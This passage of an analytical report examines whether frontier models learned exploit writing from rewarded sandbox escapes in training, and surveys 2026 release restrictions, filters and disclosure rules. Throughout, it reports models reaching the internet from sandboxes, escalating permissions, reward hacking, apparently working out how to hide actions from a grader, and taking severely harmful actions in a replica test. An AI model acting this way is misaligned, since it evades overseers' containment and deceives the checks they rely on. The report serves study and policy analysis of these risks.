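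These rates come from fairly few cases. If the sample was 300,000 transcripts, 0.01% is 30 successful escapes, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from 0.007% to 0.014%. Mistakes by the model that rated the transcripts could matter more. It would have missed break-ins that Mythos Preview disguised, and Anthropic did find one episode in which Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it was working out how to hide actions from a grader, though its written reasoning showed no sign of this. The rates could also be too high, since a flag for access escalation doesn't mean that the escalation worked or that Mythos Preview earned a reward for it.

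Anthropic has also published rates from monitoring its models in use, which are easy to confuse with the training rates. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a rate of under 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and one long task can contain hundreds, so this rate can't be compared with a share of whole training episodes. A model in use also receives no reward, so it can't have learned from these cases.

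In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it looked for training environments that would reward a model for seeking power or pursuing goals far beyond its task, and found none that scored highly. That check could easily miss a coding task with a poorly secured sandbox, because the cheating stays local and serves the assigned task.

### From 0.01% to 10,000 break-ins

Even a rate of 0.01% can mean many cases, because a frontier model goes through an enormous number of training episodes. An outside analyst extrapolated from public data that Mythos Preview went through roughly 100 million, or possibly several hundred million. Multiplying that estimate by the card's rates gives an estimated number of cases.

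| Training episodes | Attempts to reach the internet | Successes | Access escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 300 million | 150,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 |

The analyst estimates that there were about 100,000 escalations, a figure meant to be right only to the nearest power of ten. The analyst thinks errors by the rating model might change the results by a factor of two. The number of episodes is much less certain because Anthropic has not published it.

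A later disclosure makes the figure a little more believable. While investigating four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from more than one model. The transcripts came from RL environments, security tests, other evaluations and subagent logs. We can't tell how many were training episodes for Mythos Preview, but a company with that many transcripts could well have run 100 million episodes for its largest model. That would take 4,000 training steps at the 25,000 attempts per step that Xiaomi reported for MiMo-V2.6.

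CTF-Dojo improved small models at security puzzles with only 486 successful examples, far fewer than the 10,000 successes here. But those examples covered many different puzzles and came from stronger models, so each probably taught more than another repetition of a familiar trick. Security practice also made up a much larger share of Xiaomi's RL tasks, at 4%, which is 20 times the share of Mythos Preview's episodes with access escalation and 400 times the share with a successful escape to the internet. If Anthropic also used capture-the-flag puzzles or bug-finding exercises, even a small number could easily have outweighed the accidental practice.

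The analyst is about 70% confident that the break-ins meaningfully improved the model's offensive skill. The analyst predicts that without any reward hacking, Mythos Preview would have been "noticeably less capable at cyber out-of-the-box", but that a little security training could then have made it even stronger than the real model. If a little training is enough to make up the difference, the break-ins mostly brought out a skill that general training had already put within reach.

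The analyst is more confident that Anthropic was wrong to say it did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities. This seems to me the weaker claim, because unintended practice is not explicit training. However, the card's figures show that Anthropic's sentence left out something relevant.

The researcher Adam Karvonen suggested a similar idea in reply to a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about inoculation prompting. In that technique, the developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to be dishonest. Schulman said that, as a side effect, the model can spend the whole training run practising break-ins. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt have said that the OpenAI model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had probably been rewarded for breaking out of sandboxes too.

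### Willing or able?

Perhaps the most serious objection is that rewarding a model for breaking out makes it more likely to try but no better at it. If the same easy flaw always works, the model will use it more often without learning to exploit harder ones.

However, training favours successful attempts. Only about a fifth of the attempts to reach the internet succeeded, but over thousands of cases the model should still move towards methods that work. It might also learn habits that are useful well beyond sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that cyber evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity in probing surroundings and getting round obstacles. A training task that the model could break out of would favour the same habits, and unlike an evaluation, it would also change the model.

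But a model can become much less inclined to overstep while its skill at writing exploits keeps growing. In Anthropic's replica of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the best exploit writer of the three. Anthropic says it is unsure how to interpret these rates, partly because the models took the harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

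Mythos Preview's own behaviour doesn't show a simple increase in eagerness to cheat either. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its card, reports that on coding problems with no honest solution it cheated in 37.5% of cases, or 20% when told not to, which was less than any earlier Claude model. If 10,000 rewarded break-ins had mainly taught it to cheat, it should have cheated more. Later training may have removed the inclination and left the skill. In that case the hypothesis could still be true, but it would be harder to test from the finished model's behaviour.

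### How much a sandbox escape resembles an exploit

The break-ins may also have been too simple or too similar to teach much. Anthropic says "the technique" the model used to reach the internet in training matched one that testers later deliberately elicited from it. The singular suggests the model may have used only one technique. Repeating it 10,000 times would make a model very reliable at that technique but might teach it little else.

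The analyst accepts that there were probably few ways to reach the internet, but expects that the ways models escalated their access were more varied. Developers tend to close a widely useful loophole once they find it, so a model that keeps succeeding must keep finding new ones. One reader added that the model clearly didn't learn to use a single escape all the time, as it would have if one had worked everywhere.

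A commenter addressed as Sam, who appears to work at Anthropic, objected to the post's description of the behaviour as hacking Anthropic. He wrote that the model sometimes reached the internet from sandboxes that should have prevented it, but that, as far as the company knew, it never ran code on Anthropic's systems outside its sandbox. He added that it escalated its permissions only within the sandbox. He accepted the terms reward hacking and "maybe 'hacking'". The analyst reworded the title but replied that Anthropic or its suppliers had built those sandboxes to contain the model, and that the model broke them. Sam didn't dispute the estimate or the idea that the model learned from its break-ins. But if the model never had to get past the outer defences, it had less reason to develop advanced methods.

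Exploit writing also differs from most of what the card describes. Exploiting Firefox or V8 means corrupting a program's memory and building one primitive on another until the attacker's code runs. The access escalations that Anthropic lists from training involve misusing an interface or recovering hidden information. This is closer to moving through a badly configured company network, so if incidental practice helped anywhere, I would expect it to have helped there. Yet Opus 5 and Mythos 5 do about equally well on AISI's simulated networks, and Mythos 5's clearest lead is in the last stage of browser exploits. A difference in incidental practice is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two models, though such practice may have helped both.

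### Does a good programmer need the practice?

The break-ins may not be needed to explain the models' skill at exploits. One reader of the post argued that attacking software takes much the same skills as writing it, and that software is badly defended, so a very good coding model would be good at attacks anyway. Another reader replied that there is definitely a gap between writing software and attacking it, in skill or in willingness, though a model might need only a few examples to cross it. The analyst answered that skills transfer unpredictably between RL domains. For example, models are extraordinarily good at mathematics, but this has improved their other abilities much less than we might have expected.

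Coding practice helped a lot in some academic experiments on transfer and hardly at all in others, which is reason for some caution on both sides. Opus 5 can't settle the question, because it could still have learned from loopholes in its ordinary tasks.

The break-ins may also be a result of the models' skill rather than its source. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity makes it more capable of working around restrictions. Both could be true, with general training making the first escapes possible and the rewards then improving the model a little further.

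Anthropic reports in Opus 5's card that the model gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 but writes fewer complete exploits. This is another difficulty for the idea that breakouts taught exploit writing, since we might then expect the two models to write complete exploits at more similar rates. The analyst replies that Opus 5 may have gone through fewer training episodes, so the same rate of breakouts would have given it less practice. The analyst adds that the comparison comes from monitoring the models in use, so it doesn't show how often either broke out during training.

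The second reply is correct, but the analyst also suggests that Opus 5 may, if anything, have done more hacking in training, because Anthropic has probably got better at removing the habit before release. That would count against the hypothesis, since the model with more practice would be the weaker exploit writer. The replica test also suggests that the two models differ more than the monitoring implies, at least when a task pushes them to overstep.

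### Why the timing matters

Anthropic published one set of rates for all the training it sampled. Three different training histories could produce the same rates. The figures below are invented, and each half of training has the same number of episodes.

| | Episodes with an attempt, first half | Episodes with an attempt, second half | Attempts that work, first half | Attempts that work, second half |
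|---|---|---|---|---|
| More willing | 0.02% | 0.08% | 20% | 20% |
| More skilled | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5% | 35% |
| Fading | 0.08% | 0.02% | 20% | 20% |

Averaged over the two halves, all three rows give the card's 0.05% for attempts and 0.01% for successes. In the top row, the rewards made the model try to escape more often but did not make it better at escaping. In the middle row, it became seven times as likely to succeed when it tried, as we would expect if it was learning a skill. In the bottom row, most break-ins came early, when the model was weaker and its methods were presumably cruder. Later training had plenty of time to overwrite those methods.

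Anthropic says attempts to break out were rare even where they could have worked and helped, which is one reason to suspect that they did not rise steeply. They may have been rare partly because honest work usually earned more reward. If one attempt in five works and a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to break out beats honest work only on tasks the model would otherwise complete less than 20% of the time. Anthropic may also have fixed loopholes as it found them, since researchers were reviewing the transcripts throughout training.

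Success rates for each training phase would be harder to interpret if Anthropic fixed loopholes during training. A steady success rate against sandboxes that keep getting harder to break is a sign of growing skill, so Anthropic would also need to say when it closed each loophole. A rising success rate could also come from general improvement rather than practice at breaking out. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic could test saved checkpoints on exploit tasks and see whether scores rose faster after the phases with the most rewarded break-ins than after phases with similar coding practice but few break-ins.

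Anthropic can evidently do this kind of analysis, because it has done it for another behaviour. After the incidents with real systems, it searched RL transcripts for biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Biased reasoning did not become more common over training, and Anthropic took this as a sign that its environments don't directly reward it.

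The card's account of these break-ins doesn't say whether Anthropic cancelled the rewards, penalised the model or left the training as it was. The analyst suspects that Anthropic kept the results, because it would probably have mentioned discarding them. Penalising only the break-ins that a monitor catches could teach the model to hide the rest, and what the model has learned is hard to undo once millions of later episodes have built on it. The cleanest remedy would be to repair the environments and restart the RL run, which would also produce the comparison model that this dispute lacks.

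A cheaper experiment would be to copy a model partway through training, reward one copy for breaking out of sandboxes, and continue training the other as normal. Someone proposed this as a way of finding holes before the main model does, with the first copy thrown away afterwards. Before discarding it, the developer could test both copies on exploits in software that neither had seen. If the first copy cheated more but wrote no more exploits, the practice would only have made it more willing to cheat. Training a model to chase rewards and then measuring only how often it cheats would not show whether it had become better at writing exploits.

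## What does the answer change in reading a release decision?

Developers have had to decide who may use each model while the origin of its skill at writing exploits was still disputed. Some of their reasons hold whatever the origin, because a working exploit does the same damage however the model learned to write it. But the origin affects how long a restriction stays useful and what a developer should test before lifting it.

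### Who could use which model

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried most of the arrangements that lie between open sale and no release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Main limit on security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | The public | Flagged requests go to the weaker GPT-5.2 |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | No public access |
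| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | The public | New filters, on trial |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of defenders | No public access |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers the US government approved | No public access at first |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | The public | As for Fable 5, but users may search source code for flaws |
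| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders | No public access |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | The public, in stages | Limited cyber functions |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected, approved customers | No public access |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The public | Stricter defaults than GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of the exploits it could write, which Cheng and colleagues call one of the main motives for Project Glasswing. They were most worried that the model could build exploit primitives and combine them into a complete attack. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could benefit first if developers were careless about release.

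Anthropic relied on filters when it released Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the model's safeguards send certain security, biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic kept the same safeguards for Opus 5, except that it allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

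The US government intervened within days of the June launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline to comply with President Trump's directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back online for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI said the same day that it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration approved, and that it did not want this to become the long-term default.

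OpenAI gives different users different levels of access. The same request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can come from the code's owner or from a thief. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for checking identities, so that defenders could do work that filters would otherwise block. By August the company ran a larger programme, Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from the general model, and Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as trained to get better at finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, and to refuse less. OpenAI is openly describing targeted training here, which neither company had done for its earlier general models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted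 new model* (2026) reports that the announcement came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the hacking abilities it had shown in safety tests.

In November OpenAI released a security-trained version of Astra to selected Daybreak Red customers, and about two weeks later it sold GPT-6.2 to ordinary subscribers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* therefore goes too far in concluding that comparable capabilities are now available to anyone, including someone probing a bank's customer portal. An attacker would first have to get past GPT-6.2's limits. That may be possible, since in early tests both GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to bypass their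 rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of what it thinks more capable models require. It also limited its own employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the company could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

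### What stays the same under every account

The immediate danger depends on what a model can do and who can use it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview overnight to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. A defender facing such an exploit has the same time to install a patch whether the model learned to write it from security tasks or from fixing ordinary programs.

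OpenAI's formal thresholds also depend on what a model could help someone do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical capability in cybersecurity without mentioning training. A model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

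OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards that followed from GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added automatic monitors that send suspicious traffic to an older model. These safeguards would have made just as much sense if OpenAI had never trained the model to identify vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's November releases are a better illustration, because a specialist model and two general models received the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the specialist as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it was rated Critical. The two GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI sells for general work, were also rated Critical, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI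 still made different decisions about access because it judged that filters could contain the general models, whereas the specialist is meant to do what those filters block.

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold still takes judgement. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems when Irregular tested it, but that no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Someone could read those results as falling short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and knowing where the skill came from would not have made that choice easier.

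### If the skill comes mainly from targeted training

If the skill comes from targeted training, a developer could avoid it by leaving out the tasks that teach it. A promise not to train on exploits would be a meaningful safeguard, and a regulator could focus on a small part of post-training and leave ordinary coding models alone.

However, other people could add the missing exploit training. Xiaomi's disclosures allow a rough estimate of the cost. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If its security tasks cost about as much to run as the rest, they accounted for 4% of that, or roughly $100,000. A serious exploit programme would cost more, because that figure excludes the cost of building the tasks, and the tasks trained the model to reproduce bugs rather than exploit them. A government or a well-funded criminal group could still afford such a programme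 if it started from a free open model.

If the skill comes mainly from targeted training, suitable training tasks are scarce, and benchmark releases deserve attention as well as model releases. Publishing an exploit benchmark could spread the skill even without a new model, because its tasks and scorer can also be used for training. Cheng and colleagues published the harness and dataset for Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark alongside their results. That release is easy to justify if the skill comes with general progress anyway, because the tasks then mainly help people measure it. If the skill depends on targeted training, the benefit to researchers has to outweigh some help to anyone who wants to train a model for attacks.

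In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that it expected AI models specialised for cyber attacks within months, according to *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). This warning fits the targeted account. If specialised models are the main danger, intelligence agencies should look for groups that collect exploit tasks and rent computers to train on them. But if the skill is general, an attacker doesn't need a specialised model, and such a search would miss most of the danger.

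### If it comes mainly from general progress

If the skill comes from general progress, restricting one model only delays its spread, because every company that wants to sell a better coding assistant is working towards the same skill. OpenAI's recent results suggest that general progress is at least part of the cause. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI had trained both for security, so much of the increase probably comes from the stronger general model underneath, though the security training may have improved too. In June OpenAI had reported 39.5% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it has probably changed how it runs the test, and only scores from the same announcement are worth comparing.

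Cheaper models are also gaining the skill. Infobae describes an internal OpenAI test on flaws in V8 and Chrome that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved arbitrary code execution in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, in 50.5%. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, and Infobae's prices imply that GPT-6 Astra cost $10. So within about three months, a model at a fifth of the price had outperformed the one whose release OpenAI had delayed over its hacking ability. Part of the gain could come from newer training data, if the GPT-6.2 models' data covered these flaws and GPT-6 Astra's did not.

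The value of the extra time depends on when Anthropic reported each flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues committed to publishing details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it, so maintainers who heard from Anthropic on 7 April had until 20 August. Xiaomi's open model matched Mythos Preview on ExploitGym in October, after the full period had run out for every flaw reported before late May. Six months was enough for those flaws. But Anthropic had thousands more, and people had to check the most serious ones by hand before reporting them, so many maintainers will have had much less time.

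Each new model also finds flaws that its predecessors missed. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, although Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser. Defenders therefore need a head start with each new model, and the developer has to restrict access to each one.

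Defenders do seem to use the time well when they get access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review of 27 software projects by two European Union security bodies using frontier models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. Those results came from vetted users, and restriction disadvantages people outside the programme or on its lower tier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. The complaint gets stronger as open models improve, so a restriction that helped defenders in April could be hurting them a year later.

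If the skill comes from general progress, it could also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive answers may pick up skills that also work for attack. A filter on exploit requests wouldn't stop this, since the student's developer never has to ask for an exploit. OpenAI has studied the problem by comparing copies of the same student trained on what users normally see with copies also trained on the teacher's full reasoning. It has also made that reasoning harder to steal. In its own automated attacks, the average success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

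OpenAI has a commercial interest in discouraging copies of its models, but others share the concern. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that distillation helps Chinese developers stay closer behind American ones, and that Chinese models that could match Mythos's cyber capabilities would make state-backed intrusions worse.

If the skill is a by-product of general progress, slowing its spread means slowing general training. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has floated two ways to do that, either limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research or blocking the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. If the skill comes from targeted training instead, either measure would restrict far more training than is needed to prevent exploits.

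### If it takes both

A general model without exploit practice may then score low on every exploit test but score high after one short training run. In the invented example from earlier, a strong model succeeded on 20% of exploit tasks without practice and 60% with it. A developer that tested only the finished model would base its release decision on the 20% success rate, even though someone able to retrain the model could raise it to 60%.

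Tests before release should include fine-tuning. The developer would take a version of the model without refusals, train it on exploit tasks, and then measure how well it writes exploits for software those tasks didn't cover. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was a limited version of this. It found a small gain, but that result can't be used to predict the gain in today's stronger open models, so each new release needs its own test.

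The case for such a test is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model like Opus 5 unless the developer offers fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. For a closed model, the test is more useful as a warning about what rivals with similar general models could soon build.

OpenAI already has much of this information about its own models. It sells general models and further-trained versions of them, and the difference between the two shows what extra security training adds. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, including tasks that Astra doesn't refuse, so fewer refusals can't explain the whole gain. If OpenAI published the scores of both models in each pair and the amount of training that separates them, outsiders could better judge how close the public model is to having the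 skill than they can from its score alone.

A fine-tuning test creates the model that the developer is worried about, which the developer then has to guard or delete. The result also depends on how good the testers are at training. If a skilled team works for a week and produces no jump in exploit-writing skill, attackers with less money probably can't produce one either, but a foreign government might.

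### Leaving out cyber training as a safeguard

Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This safeguard has a clear advantage over a filter, because a user who talks a model out of its refusals still can't get an exploit that the model is unable to write. Anthropic's delay in November and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.2's refusals both suggest that filters are hard to keep up to standard, so a second safeguard that doesn't depend on them is valuable.

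Anthropic already uses a weaker model in this way. When Fable 5's filters flag a request as risky, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which would seldom produce a full exploit even if it complied. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same fallback for Opus 5, where a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of risk on every request.

But avoiding cyber tasks in training can't by itself keep the main models harmless. Anthropic says Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training either, yet it writes exploits far too often to serve as a fallback. Anthropic can keep using Opus 4.8 as the fallback for as long as it likes, but customers will find it more and more disappointing as the main models improve.

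Leaving exploit practice out of training may delay the skill by only a few months. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 reached Mythos Preview's level in July, three and a half months after Mythos Preview's announcement. If Mythos Preview had substantial exploit practice and Opus 5 had none, leaving it out delayed the skill by roughly that long. Opus 5 was still behind on the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests, so the delay there would be longer. If Mythos Preview had no such practice either, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of leaving it out.

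Defenders also need exploits, so a developer that leaves the skill out of its general models may still train a specialist model for vetted users, as OpenAI does. It then has to protect that specialist from theft. OpenAI's experience also suggests that training a separate specialist doesn't keep the general models below the Critical threshold. Unless OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 substantial security training, its general models reached that threshold through general progress.

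Leaving out cyber training is therefore worth doing for a model that will be widely available, as long as the developer treats it as a supplement. It is least effective for open-weight models, because anyone can add the missing training. By itself, it is also a poor reason to loosen filters, since the developer can directly measure what the model can do. Anthropic's decision to let Opus 5 users search source code seems reasonable because the model was well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation in tests, and it would be equally reasonable if Anthropic had said nothing about training.

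### How the forecasts of spread have fared

Several people tried to predict how soon others would have what Mythos Preview's first users had.

| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos-level models widely available in 6 to 12 months | 22 May | The window opened on 22 November; partly met |
| Millidge: open models match Mythos Preview's security skills within a year | April | Matched on ExploitGym in October, behind on ExploitBench |
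| AISI: leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks | July | About 6 months on ExploitGym, longer on ExploitBench |
| Five Eyes: models specialised for cyber attacks within months | June | Specialised models exist, for approved defenders |

The forecast that Cheng and colleagues made for Anthropic depends on what "widely available" means. If a model behind filters counts, Anthropic fulfilled the forecast itself 18 days later, when it released Fable 5 to the public. It presumably knew the release was coming, so the forecast makes more sense as a claim about models that people can use for exploits without much hindrance. On that reading, the only evidence so far is one test of Xiaomi's open model.

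The ExploitBench results support the forecasts less well. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored about 21 points below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced six months earlier. The two scores come from different companies, but both reported 70% for Opus 5, so they were probably using the same measure. Millidge's forecast runs until April 2027 and could still come true in full, but so far it has come true only on the test most favourable to it.

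The same gap matters for AISI's estimate. A lag of about six months on ExploitGym is well within its range. On ExploitBench, if no other open model has caught up with Mythos Preview, the lag had reached almost eight months by December. One explanation is that a single figure for "cyber tasks" combines a shorter lag in finding and reproducing bugs with a longer one in finishing exploits, which would fit the differences between Xiaomi's models and the frontier. All these lags also start from a public announcement, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so open models are further behind the leading companies' internal models than these lags suggest.

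The Five Eyes forecast came true quickly if a specialised model for defenders counts. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber seven weeks after the warning, and its ability to develop exploit chains would be just as useful to attackers. The alliance was presumably more worried about models that attackers control, and an attacker who had trained one would have little reason to announce it.

A range is more useful than any one date for judging a restriction on a frontier model's exploit writing. Such a restriction seems to give between six months and a year before an open model matches the frontier model, and less before a rival company's model does. These times would shrink if open-model developers began training their models directly on exploits.

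### Did the restriction serve as publicity?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly to advertise it. Calling a product too dangerous to sell draws more attention than an ordinary launch, and in April outsiders could check very little of the evidence. The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less revenue than it seemed, because many customers might not have bought the preview at its price. *Behold Mythos!* puts the price of the June models at about half that of the preview and twice that of Opus 4.8, which makes the preview about four times as expensive as Opus 4.8.

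Carlini and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that their claims were hard to verify while the flaws remained unpatched, and they published cryptographic hashes of their unpublished reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, so when a report is released, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April. This guards against inventing discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't show that the discoveries were important.

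Later tests provide stronger evidence of a real jump in exploit writing. AISI and the creators of ExploitBench have now examined Mythos Preview's work, so the case no longer rests on Anthropic's word. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out a plan of attack that Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed with another expert and that the two had dismissed as too complex. The claims about finding flaws are less well supported.

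If Anthropic wanted publicity, it also got more than it could have wanted. O'Brien quotes the investor David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that Amodei had come to Washington and effectively announced that he had created a "cyber weapon". Some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the heightened scrutiny of AI releases, and the administration's directive took its two newest models off the market. A warning can be sincere and also good for business, so the company's motives don't settle much. The tests show that there was a capability to restrict, regardless of why the company issued the warning or how it was worded.

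### What developers have to disclose about training

No US or EU law appears to require developers to tell the public whether they trained a model to write exploits.

The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation of the training process that the EU's AI Office can request. The published summary mainly covers broad kinds and sources of data, and a developer could complete it without listing its reinforcement learning tasks. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to describe their training methods and data in a report to the AI Office. A regulator could use that report to ask about security tasks, but the public wouldn't necessarily see the answer.

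California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A separate California law requires a high-level summary of training datasets. Neither law has specific requirements for security training. The federal executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien notes that the order describes participation as voluntary. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has suggested legislation that would let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. That would be a much stronger power than a right to information.

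The public knows about cyber training from companies that chose to discuss it, such as Xiaomi about its bug-reproduction tasks and OpenAI about GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic has now given outside evaluators, including METR, what CyberScoop calls "employee-like access" to its models. Access to a model allows much better tests of what it can do, but evaluators would also need the training records to check a company's statement that it kept cyber tasks out of training.

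A rule requiring developers to report the exploit tasks they train on would be more useful if targeted training is the main source of the skill, because the reports would give regulators early warning of dangerous models. If general progress is the main source, the developer of the most dangerous model might have nothing to report. To cover both cases, the rule would have to require developers to disclose both the security tasks used in training and the model's exploit scores before and after a standard amount of fine-tuning, so that they could not comply just by leaving out a category of tasks.
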